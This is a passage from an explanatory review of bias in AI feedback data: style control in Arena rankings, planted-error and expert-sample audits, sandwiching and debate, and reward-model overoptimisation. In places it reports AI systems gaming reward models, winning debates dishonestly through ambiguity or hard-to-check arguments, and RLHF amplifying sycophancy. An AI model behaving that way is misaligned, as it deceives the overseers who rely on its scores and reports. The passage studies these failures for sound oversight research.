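where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) turns log-odds into a probability. The θ terms represent the models' general strength, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term contains the difference in length, divided by its usual spread s. The tanh function levels off, so an answer ten times as long gains little more than one five times as long. After fitting all the terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and calculated how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The verbose version's win rate fell to 51.6% and the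 concise version's rose to 41.9%.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking by human voters from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues treated the Arena as a "silver standard" and acknowledged that its voters may also respond to surface features. The improvement suggests that the AI judge had favored longer answers more than people did, but it can't show how much people should care about length.

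The regression can separate length from quality only if each model sometimes writes long answers and sometimes short ones, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. A developer could also game the regression by cutting off answers to questions the model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's corrected score. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first.

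### Style control in the Arena ranking

The Arena team applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: length, headings, bold text and lists. If β is a model's strength and γ<sub>f</sub> is the effect of feature f,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\right), \qquad z_f \propto \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

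Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths measures it relative to how long the answers are. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) therefore count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but for a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

Suppose that two models, Brief and Wordy, meet 1,000 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, length is the only style feature, and z is +1 when Wordy's answer is the longer one and −1 when Brief's is:

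| | Comparisons | Wordy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy's answer is longer | 800 | 60% |
| Brief's answer is longer | 200 | 30% |
| All comparisons | 1,000 | 54% |

Wordy leads in the ordinary ranking. But if D is Wordy's strength minus Brief's, the log-odds of the two win rates give

$$D + \gamma = 0.41, \qquad D - \gamma = -0.85$$

so D is −0.22 and γ is 0.63. At equal length, Wordy would win only 44.5% of the time, and Brief moves into first place.

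Li and colleagues saw changes like this in the real ranking. Two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The style-controlled ranking has been the Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Arena team has since published a similar correction for positive or negative sentiment in *Sentiment Control*.

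Huang and colleagues used style control in their own experiment, in which AI agents trained chatbots and people voted on the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before the correction, and the two were about level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095. In a second round, the corrected ratings again put the two companies' chatbots about level, but in 65 direct comparisons during a follow-up, NVIDIA's won 39 and lost 18. Some of those comparisons involved web searches, which the ratings exclude. Even without the searches, the two measures could differ, because the corrected rating estimates what people would choose if the answers had the same style, while the direct comparisons used answers with different styles.

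### When length is part of the quality

Both corrections assume that length has no value of its own. The coefficient γ includes any bias towards length and any real benefit that comes with it:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{bias}} + \gamma_{\text{merit}}$$

Votes alone cannot show how much of a style effect reflects merit and how much reflects bias. Style control in effect assumes that γ<sub>merit</sub> is zero, just as the distance correction assumed a constant population of galaxies. A model that earns votes by explaining its reasoning therefore loses credit for the explanation as well as for any padding. The same assumption is safe for order, because an answer's position on the screen cannot make it better.

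In the example, suppose an experiment with identical content showed that only 0.2 of the 0.63 was bias. Subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds whenever Wordy's answer was longer, and adding 0.2 whenever Brief's was, would still leave Wordy ahead with 51% of the wins. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the length effect is bias, which the regression doesn't measure.

Li and colleagues acknowledged the problem. A step-by-step solution, for example, may be both longer and better. They planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but their later work on sentiment is also observational. Zilinskas and colleagues tried an indirect check, asking whether style control made the Compar:IA ranking agree better with ability tests that do not rely on people's preferences. Correcting for formatting made agreement slightly worse on all seven tests, though each difference could be due to chance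 and some tests covered only ten models. If the preference for formatting were mostly bias, the correction would have been expected to improve agreement.

The estimated effect of a feature also depends on which other features the regression includes. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 27% when the regression included bold text alone, by 19% when it also included other formatting, and by 11% when it also included length and language. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, so the regression has to split the effect between length and bold text. Their fullest correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. They recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side, which at least shows readers how much the correction changes the rankings.

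### Correcting a reward model

A developer could add a length term to a reward model too. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a simple reward model is already a logistic regression on the differences between answers. If ℓ is an answer's length, the new formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

After training, the developer would discard the length term and use r alone.

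Adding a separate length term to a reward model often won't work without a further restriction. In the Arena ranking, each model has a single strength, which cannot vary with the length of individual answers. A reward model, however, can easily infer length from the text it scores. Adding cℓ to r and subtracting c from γ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the preference for length can remain in r despite the separate term.

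The developer has to prevent the reward r from tracking length, for example by penalising any correlation between the two during training. Hayes and colleagues' selector lost nothing by ignoring which way a spiral galaxy winds, but training a reward model to ignore length may also teach it to ignore useful detail.

### Ties, skipped items and filtered pairs

A dataset can be biased even if every recorded choice is correct. Galaxy Zoo's false surplus of anticlockwise spirals arose mostly because volunteers recognised anticlockwise galaxies as spirals more often than clockwise ones, not because they mistook the direction. Ties can have the same effect in preference data.

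Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in exactly half of them. When the longer answer is better, 80% of raters choose it and 20% declare a tie. When the shorter one is better, its advantage is harder to notice, so 50% choose it and 50% declare a tie. If the developer drops the ties, longer answers have 400 wins and shorter ones have 250, and a reward model will learn that people prefer the longer answer 62% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Huang and colleagues did, lowers this figure to 57.5%, which is still above the correct 50%. Swapping the order would not reveal the problem, since it does not depend on which answer comes first.

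Researchers often discard a large share of the data in this way. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped ties, following earlier work on style control. Wang and colleagues did not let raters declare a tie between two acceptable answers, hoping they would look harder for differences. Raters could, however, skip tasks they found difficult. The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, removed the 10% of tasks where even these disagreed widely, and left out another 22% where the average showed no clear preference. Agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

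That increase does not show that the labels became more accurate. If four raters score a pair −3, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the method drops the −3 and records a preference for the second. The dissenting rater may have been careless or may have been the only one to notice a false statement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise tested its models only on pairs where one answer seemed "much better", because people were less consistent about slight preferences. This makes the test data cleaner but leaves out the close cases, where order and style probably matter most.

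Removing careless raters can also change what the data show. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The new labels may be better, but the remaining raters' consistency isn't enough to show that. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers. This rule is reasonable, but it probably removes more votes on long answers because people are more likely to skim them.

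Publishing the numbers of ties, skips and exclusions for longer and shorter answers would show where the data had become lopsided. To tell whether raters overlooked the merits of the shorter answers or whether those answers really had fewer, researchers also need pairs in which they already know which answer is better.

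## Planted errors and expert samples in AI feedback

A developer can measure how often raters miss a flaw by planting known mistakes in AI answers, mixing those answers into the ordinary work and counting how many reviewers notice, much as astronomers hide simulated lenses among real galaxies. The developer can then use the detection rate to estimate how many errors exist from the number that reviewers report. Alternatively, experts can label a small random sample of real answers, which shows how far the crowd's labels differ from theirs on average. Both methods need someone who knows the right answer, so neither works directly on outputs that are too hard for any expert to judge.

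### Bugs planted in code

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three tries, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

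Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They came from the same pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and typically had five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues blamed short reviews most, then gaps in the reviewers' knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), then the difficulty of the bugs. More reviewers would help more with the first cause than the second, because people who have never used a library tend to miss the same misuse of it.

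The study also used natural bugs, which raters had already found in ChatGPT's code. These were less severe than the planted bugs and easier to catch, partly because a rater had already caught each one. Neither set included natural bugs that every rater had missed.

Raters probably missed many errors in ChatGPT's training data. CriticGPT reviewed answers from that data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% had their ratings lowered that much. The comparison is not quite fair, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and sometimes reports problems that do not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. But it suggests that a second vote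 alone would have exposed only some of the errors.

### What human reviewers catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured detection rates for particular flaws. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%, but the rate depended heavily on the defect:

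| What the faulty code did | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Kept a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

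With about a dozen people per defect, the individual rates are rough, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to attribute to chance.

In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed it, often because they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced the evidence but misread it, and in the other four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

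Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed a defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed one. This is evidence against the UK AI Security Institute's idea of weighting raters by confidence, at least for errors of this kind.

The test also seems to have changed how people worked. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of defects before this feedback and 51% after it, and one recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the rise. But reviewers who know that someone is planting errors may also be more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate could be higher than in their ordinary work.

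Specialists miss many planted errors too. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI judge's scores for educational videos. The researchers had replaced some scores with ones that were at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. The experts had instructions to verify the scores and not simply copy them, but did not know that anyone had altered any. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Larger errors were easier to catch:

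| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, about two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to a summary of the research in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

### From flags to an error rate

Suppose that reviewers flag a share F of all answers as flawed. Their detection rate is d, their false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers that they flag) is a, and the true share of flawed answers is π. The flags come from flawed answers that reviewers caught and sound answers that they flagged by mistake:

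$$F = d\pi + a(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{F-a}{d-a}$$

If reviewers flag 30% of answers, catch 60% of planted errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, the true error rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 40%. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 are flawed, and reviewers flag 240 of those and 60 of the 600 sound ones, for a total of 300. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It corrects the overall error rate but does not identify the flawed answers that reviewers missed.

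Now suppose that the AI system's own errors are subtler than the planted ones, so that reviewers catch only 45% of them. The same flags then imply an error rate of 0.20/0.35, or 57%. The estimate is very sensitive to this choice:

| Detection rate for real errors | Estimated share of answers with errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 29% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 45% | 57% |
| 30% | 100% |

The flags don't show which row is right. Planting more errors of the wrong kind would only measure the wrong detection rate more precisely.

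The correction also has ordinary statistical error, which Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) work out for AI judges in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. If reviewers look at M ordinary answers, n<sub>1</sub> answers with planted errors and n<sub>0</sub> answers known to be sound, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(d-a)^2}\left[\frac{F(1-F)}{M} + \frac{\pi^2 d(1-d)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 a(1-a)}{n_0}\right]$$

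With 1,000 ordinary answers, 100 known errors and 100 known sound answers, the 40% estimate has a standard error of about 6.1 percentage points. Reviewing a million ordinary answers would reduce this only to 5.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 known answers. The formula also requires reviewers who can tell good answers from bad. If they flag only 8% of real errors, as with the back-to-back classes, and also flag 8% of sound answers, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information.

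Assuming a fixed detection rate can even make a worse system look better. Suppose a model makes errors in 40% of its answers, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct answers. They flag 30% of all answers. A new model makes errors in 50% of its answers, but reviewers catch only 35% of them. With the same rate of false flags, they now flag 22.5% of answers. A developer who still assumes a detection rate of 60% will estimate that the error rate has fallen to 25%.

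The astronomers' simpler formula, based on purity and completeness, suits cases where one item can contain several errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, ranging from 67% of mathematical ones to 54% of faulty cross-references. Dividing 263 by 0.6 suggests that the 60 papers contained about 440 mistakes, or about seven per paper rather than the four confirmed. That estimate holds only if the papers' own mistakes were as easy to find as the planted ones.

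### Making planted errors realistic

An AI system's own errors may be harder to catch than errors that people plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors often will not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know what to look for, and that training on human feedback favours work that appears correct to human judges. The argument is plausible, but the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted were harder to catch than the natural ones in the comparison set. Which kind is harder to catch probably depends on who plants the errors and how hard they try.

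To be realistic, planted errors need to be of the right kinds as well as the right difficulty. CriticGPT, which learned mostly from planted bugs, came to miss many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. In the teaching study, Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, which made the test fair but removed a kind of error that experts do miss. One of the videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted it as essentially correct, while the AI judge caught the mistake. The first Space Warps search had a similar gap because it left out the hardest simulated lenses.

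Omissions are especially easy to overlook when designing a test, since planting an error usually means adding or changing something. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI judges of medical notes. When the researchers added or altered a statement, the judges scored the flawed note below the original 79–94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When they removed a fact, this fell to 50–63%, where 50% is chance. Doctors may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Detection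 rates for AI reviewers may therefore be a poor guide to those for human reviewers.

Omissions are also hard to plant because real notes often repeat a fact. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed Fox and colleagues' checks. Most of the failures left some trace of the fact or made the note read unnaturally. A test made up only of complete omissions would therefore miss the more common case where part of the information remains.

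The severity of a planted error can also differ from what its designers intended. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and meant each one to be clinically significant, but the radiologists reviewing the reports judged 71% of the invented findings they noticed to be insignificant. A reviewer who lets such an error pass may have missed it or decided that it did not matter.

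McAleese and colleagues suggest training AI models to plant the errors, which might make them more like the mistakes models naturally make. Developers can also check realism afterwards by comparing the planted errors with errors that reviewers missed but users or later tests exposed, to see which kinds the planted set lacks. These missed errors alone cannot be used to estimate the detection rate, because reviewers caught none of them and the estimate would be zero.

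### Correcting the crowd with a small expert sample

An expert sample avoids the problem of realism because it contains real answers with their real errors. The crowd labels a large number of answers, experts label a small random sample of them, and the average difference between the expert and crowd labels on that sample is used to correct the crowd's overall figure. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to correct a model's predictions, and the arithmetic is the same for crowd labels.

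If c is the crowd's label for an answer and e is the experts', the estimate is the crowd's mean over N answers plus the mean gap over a separate sample of n answers:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j - c_j), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma_c^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{e-c}^2}{n}$$

Here σ<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the crowd's labels and σ<sub>e−c</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the gap.

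Suppose a crowd approves 78% of 10,000 answers. In a further random sample of 400, the crowd approves 320 and experts approve 272. The experts reject 56 answers that the crowd approved and approve eight that it rejected, so their approval rate is 12 points lower (48/400). Subtracting this gap from 78% gives a corrected approval rate of 66%. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the experts' labels alone. Using the crowd's biased labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 170 expert labels would.

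The size of the shared bias does not affect this precision, but variation in the gap between crowd and expert labels does. If a crowd scored every answer exactly two points too high, the gap would never vary and a single expert label would reveal it. If the crowd and the experts instead disagreed on 30% of answers, equally often in each direction, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the experts' labels alone would give a more precise estimate. Later versions of the method reduce this problem by giving the crowd's labels less weight when they predict the experts' labels poorly, although Choi and colleagues note that estimating the weight adds uncertainty when there are few expert labels. Crowds can be a fairly good guide on at least some tasks. Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) found that non-experts' judgements of whether statements were true often agreed with those of experts.

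An average correction can still be wrong for particular kinds of answer. The gap of −12 points might combine −40 points for confidently worded answers, which make up a fifth of answers, with −5 points for the rest. If another model writes 60% of its answers in a confident tone, its correction should be −26 points. The average correction would reduce a crowd approval rate of 85% to 73% instead of 59%. Measuring the gap separately for each kind of answer, as Galaxy Zoo did for each kind of galaxy, fixes this, but it requires more expert labels and somebody has to suspect that tone matters.

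The sample also has to be random, because sending experts only the answers that look doubtful would leave out confident mistakes. Choi and colleagues group answers by the AI system's stated confidence, sample at random within each group and weight the results by group size. They tested this on exam questions with known answers, 80.5% of which GPT-5.5 had answered correctly. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was about 2.5 points. With the same number of labels for each group, it was 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups.

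Choi and colleagues also tested whether using human labels to measure an AI judge's error rates, then relying on the judge to evaluate the model, takes fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly. It did in only six of 56 pairings of a model and a judge, even with unlimited free judgements from the AI. It never did on a second set of questions that included images. Many judges were accurate overall but approved too many wrong answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is 80% accurate even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

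Random samples are inefficient for finding rare errors, as the Euclid lens search showed. If one answer in 100 contains a dangerous flaw, experts will see about four such answers in a sample of 400. Planted errors are more useful here because a developer can make as many as it needs.

### When the experts are wrong too

If experts make mistakes, the correction moves the crowd's labels towards the experts' opinion, which may itself be biased. Choi and colleagues work out the consequences mathematically, though they do not test them on data. Suppose that experts approve 95% of good answers and 20% of flawed ones. If they approve 66% of all answers, the formula for flags, applied to approvals, gives the true share of good answers:

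$$\frac{0.66 - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20} \approx 61\%$$

The second correction increases the uncertainty. The standard error in the earlier example rises from 2.0 to 2.6 points if the experts' error rates are known exactly, and to about 3.8 points if the rates are estimated from tests on 100 good and 100 flawed answers. Having experts label more ordinary answers reduces only part of this uncertainty.

If nobody knows the experts' error rates, one expert label per answer is not enough to determine the true figure. Choi and colleagues suggest repeated labels or another stage of expert review, but repeated labels help only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes.

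Shared errors can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose experts approve 20 of 100 flawed answers because of their persuasive tone. If an AI judge approves the same 20, it agrees with the experts on every flawed answer and appears never to approve one, although it approves a fifth of them. Choi and colleagues' correction for this problem would fail here because, like Dawid and Skene's method, it assumes that, for a given true answer, one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

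### Tests, proofs and outcomes

Some answers can be checked without expert opinion. A developer can hide the result of the check from raters, ask them to judge the answers, and count how often the raters are right. This measures how well raters detect an AI system's own errors, so the developer doesn't need to plant any.

McAleese and colleagues tried this with difficult programming problems. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which, without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, and critiques from an AI model did not help significantly. ChatGPT rarely solved problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the researchers had to generate many attempts to find passing solutions. The critic had much less computing power, which may be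 why it could not find the bugs.

Code can pass every test and still be wrong. The code containing Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects passed every test, so a developer who treated the automatic checks as ground truth would have counted it as correct and marked down the participants who objected to it.

Formal proofs are more secure because a proof-checking program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones, so it can identify a valid proof that no rater has understood. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Failure to find a proof also does not show that a claim is false.

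Researchers can check forecasts and some kinds of advice against what happens later, but a single outcome is weak evidence. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% is worse than a forecast of 60%, but it will look better 60% of the time. Researchers would need to compare forecasts over many events before using the results to score raters, and by then the AI system may be out of date.

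All three checks work best on questions with definite answers. A rater's record on code may be a poor guide to how well they judge medical advice or an essay, where different kinds of flaw matter.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Researchers choose questions that the system answers better than non-experts but that experts can answer reliably, so the system's ability is "sandwiched" between the two groups. Non-experts then try to find the right answers with the system's help or with some other method of supervision. The researchers hide the experts' answers until the end, then use them to score the results. If the method works, the non-experts should do better than either they or the system would alone.

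McAleese and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model passed both of these tests on exam questions and on questions about written passages. In a later experiment with a similar structure, by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched the AI's answers were right slightly less often than the AI alone.

In other experiments, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. These debates have mostly used short science-fiction stories that the judge has not read, and McAleese and colleagues cite evidence that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They consider this setting valuable for early research but too artificial to show how well debate works in practice. The judge could understand the answer after reading the story, but someone assessing advanced research might not understand it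 even with the full text.

A more natural comparison is between people whose skills really differ. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

### Beyond any expert

Sandwiching works because experts can supply the answers at the end. For outputs that no expert can judge, developers have to extrapolate from easier ones. This can be uncertain even over a short distance, as the detection rates for teaching scores show. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 55%, 41% and 29% of errors of four, three and two points. A straight-line extrapolation suggests they would catch about 16% of one-point errors. But they also objected to about 10% of correct scores, and the midpoint between that rate and the 29% for two-point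 errors gives an estimate of about 20%. If experts flagged 12% of a system's scores, and all its errors were of one point, a 16% detection rate would imply that 33% of the scores were wrong, while a 20% detection rate would imply 20%.

That example had a known value at each end, but for questions beyond expert ability, there is no known value at the harder end. Detection might decline gradually, or it might drop suddenly once reviewers lack a concept they need, as it did when all 12 experts accepted the error about DNA replication.

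Researchers could test an extrapolation by estimating detection rates on questions that beginners can judge, then predicting the rates on harder questions before checking them against experts' answers. An accurate prediction would make a slightly longer extrapolation more credible, but it could not guarantee that the trend continues on questions too hard for the experts.

So far, researchers have put more effort into helping people judge difficult outputs than into predicting how often those judgements will be wrong. Critic models and debates are both meant to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones. According to AISI, early experiments with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language or by making a complicated argument whose flaw was too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination in 2020 to deal with the ambiguity, but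 later experiments with people have not always used it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a new kind of debate to deal with the complicated arguments and worked out in theory when it would avoid the problem. AISI says it still needs to be tested with human participants.

Without a method for checking answers that experts can't judge, a developer can still calculate limits on a system's accuracy. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the case where only some answers have labels. If experts can reliably judge 70% of a system's answers and find 90% of those correct, the system is right at least 63% of the time. It is right at most 93% of the time, which would require all the answers experts can't judge to be correct. Checking more of the answers that experts can judge will not narrow that range.

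## What training does to biased labels

A neural network that learns from human labels also learns the labellers' shared errors. Astronomers have measured this in networks trained on Galaxy Zoo votes and have partly corrected it. With human feedback on AI, developers then use the learned scores to change the AI system itself, which can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong tendency in the system's answers.

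### Networks that copy the volunteers

In a 2021 workshop paper, *A debiasing framework for deep learning applied to the morphological classification of galaxies*, Medina-Rosales and Cabrera-Vives tested whether a network would learn volunteers' tendency to call blurred discs smooth. Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller extended the work in *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning* (2023). They trained a network on the majority labels of 97,600 Galaxy Zoo 2 galaxies and tested it on another 12,192.

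The score L measures the bias by comparing the mix of labels in poor images with the mix in the sharpest images of similar galaxies. Sharpness here is a galaxy's apparent size divided by the blur of the image, and it tends to fall with distance.

| Source of the labels | Bias score L |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' raw votes | 0.370 |
| Network trained on the raw votes | 0.378 |
| Hart and colleagues' debiased votes | 0.311 |
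| Network trained on the debiased votes | 0.326 |
| New method, trained on the raw votes | 0.287 |

Each score has an error of about 0.01, so the ordinary networks were about as biased as the labels they learned from. The network trained on raw votes matched the volunteers' labels, including incorrect ones, for 92% of galaxies.

### Training a network to allow for the bias

Hayes and colleagues could hide winding direction from their spiral selector, but nobody can hide the blur in a picture from a network that has to look at the picture. Medina-Rosales and colleagues instead built the volunteers' mistakes into the training formula. They assumed that volunteers never mistake a smooth galaxy for a disc, and that they call a disc smooth with probability

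$$m = e^{-\alpha^2/(2\theta^2)}$$

where α is the sharpness of the image and θ sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as sharpness improves. With their estimate of θ = 11.25, volunteers would call 67% of discs smooth when α is 10, 21% when it is 20 and 3% when it is 30.

If the network gives a galaxy a probability p of being a disc, the probability that volunteers label it smooth is then

$$(1-p) + p\,m$$

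Suppose the network puts p at 80% and the volunteers' label is "smooth". Ordinary training gives that label a probability of only 20% and pushes the network strongly towards "smooth". With the new formula, the label's probability is 74% in a poor image (α = 10), so the label has little effect on the network. In a sharp image (α = 30) the probability is 22%, and the label still has a substantial effect. After training, the network needs only the image to make a prediction.

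The method reduced the bias score by less than a quarter. To estimate θ, the researchers assumed that the true share of discs is the same at every level of sharpness. Bamford and colleagues assumed less, because they compared only galaxies of similar size and luminosity. The method also treats all discs at a given sharpness alike, although volunteers must find bold arms easier to see than faint ones. Medina-Rosales and Cabrera-Vives acknowledged this drawback. Their paper also reports a simpler bias score that does not account for galaxies' true properties, and Hart and colleagues' debiased votes did better than the new method on that score (0.268 against 0.338).

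Sharper images provide a more independent check. The 2023 study found Hubble images of 11 galaxies that the new method had relabelled from "smooth" to "disc". Eight had visible spiral arms and three were unclear. This is good evidence that the network can recognise some discs that volunteers missed, but these 11 galaxies don't show how many it still misses.

### Lens finders trained on their own discoveries

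The 2026 Euclid search for gravitational lenses had a related problem. Holloway and colleagues describe a first search of 200 square degrees with preliminary networks. Experts graded the highest-scoring objects and identified 701 definite and 544 probable lenses, which the team used to train the next networks. Experts can remove false lenses from the training set, but they never see real lenses that scored low. If the first networks find 80% of one kind of lens and 40% of another that is equally common, the next training set will contain twice as many of the first kind, and repeated rounds could make the imbalance worse.

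The team took three precautions. It added simulated lenses to the training sets to include shapes that the networks had not yet found. Although a combination of two networks performed best overall, the team used several because they tended to find different kinds of lens. It also searched its random sample of 50,000 objects for kinds of lens that the networks missed.

All five definite lenses in that sample had scored high enough to go straight to the experts. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited, because networks that missed 45% of such lenses would still find all five about one time in 20. Five lenses are also far too few to show whether the networks tend to miss a particular kind.

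### When the answers change

Biased labels don't change the galaxies that volunteers classify. Even circular training affects only which gravitational lenses astronomers find, and another random patch of sky will still contain the kinds they missed. But training an AI system on a reward model changes the answers it writes, giving them more of whatever the raters over-rewarded.

Suppose that a reward model's score is

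$$\text{score} = q + 0.5\,z$$

where q is an answer's true quality and z is an irrelevant style feature, such as a confident tone. Among the system's ordinary answers, q and z are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√1.25, or 0.894. For normally distributed features, the score picks the better of two random answers with probability

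$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.894)}{\pi} \approx 85\%$$

Suppose the developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by true quality would give an average quality of 2.508. Choosing by score gives 0.894 times as much, or 2.243, so the style feature lowers average quality by about 0.26. The average amount of the style feature also rises from 0 to about 1.12, so a typical chosen answer has more of it than 87% of ordinary answers do.

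Selection still helps in this example, since the chosen answers are much better than average ones. A rarer error can do more damage. Suppose a second reward model judges quality perfectly except that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it the top score. Answers with the trick are of average quality. This reward model is right on about 99.9% of pairs, yet it does worse than the first one under heavy selection:

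| Answers to choose from | Style, first model | Quality, first model | Quality, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.90 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

The trick hardly ever appears among 10 answers, but among 10,000 at least one almost certainly has it, and that answer gets the highest score. Accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore poorly predicts how a reward model will behave when a system is trained to maximise its score.

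### From a slight preference to a habit

Most developers train the system to write high-scoring answers instead of choosing from a large batch. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this affects behaviour. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer y to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta\, r(y)}$$

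where r is the score and β is the pressure to maximise it. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the system's earlier behaviour.

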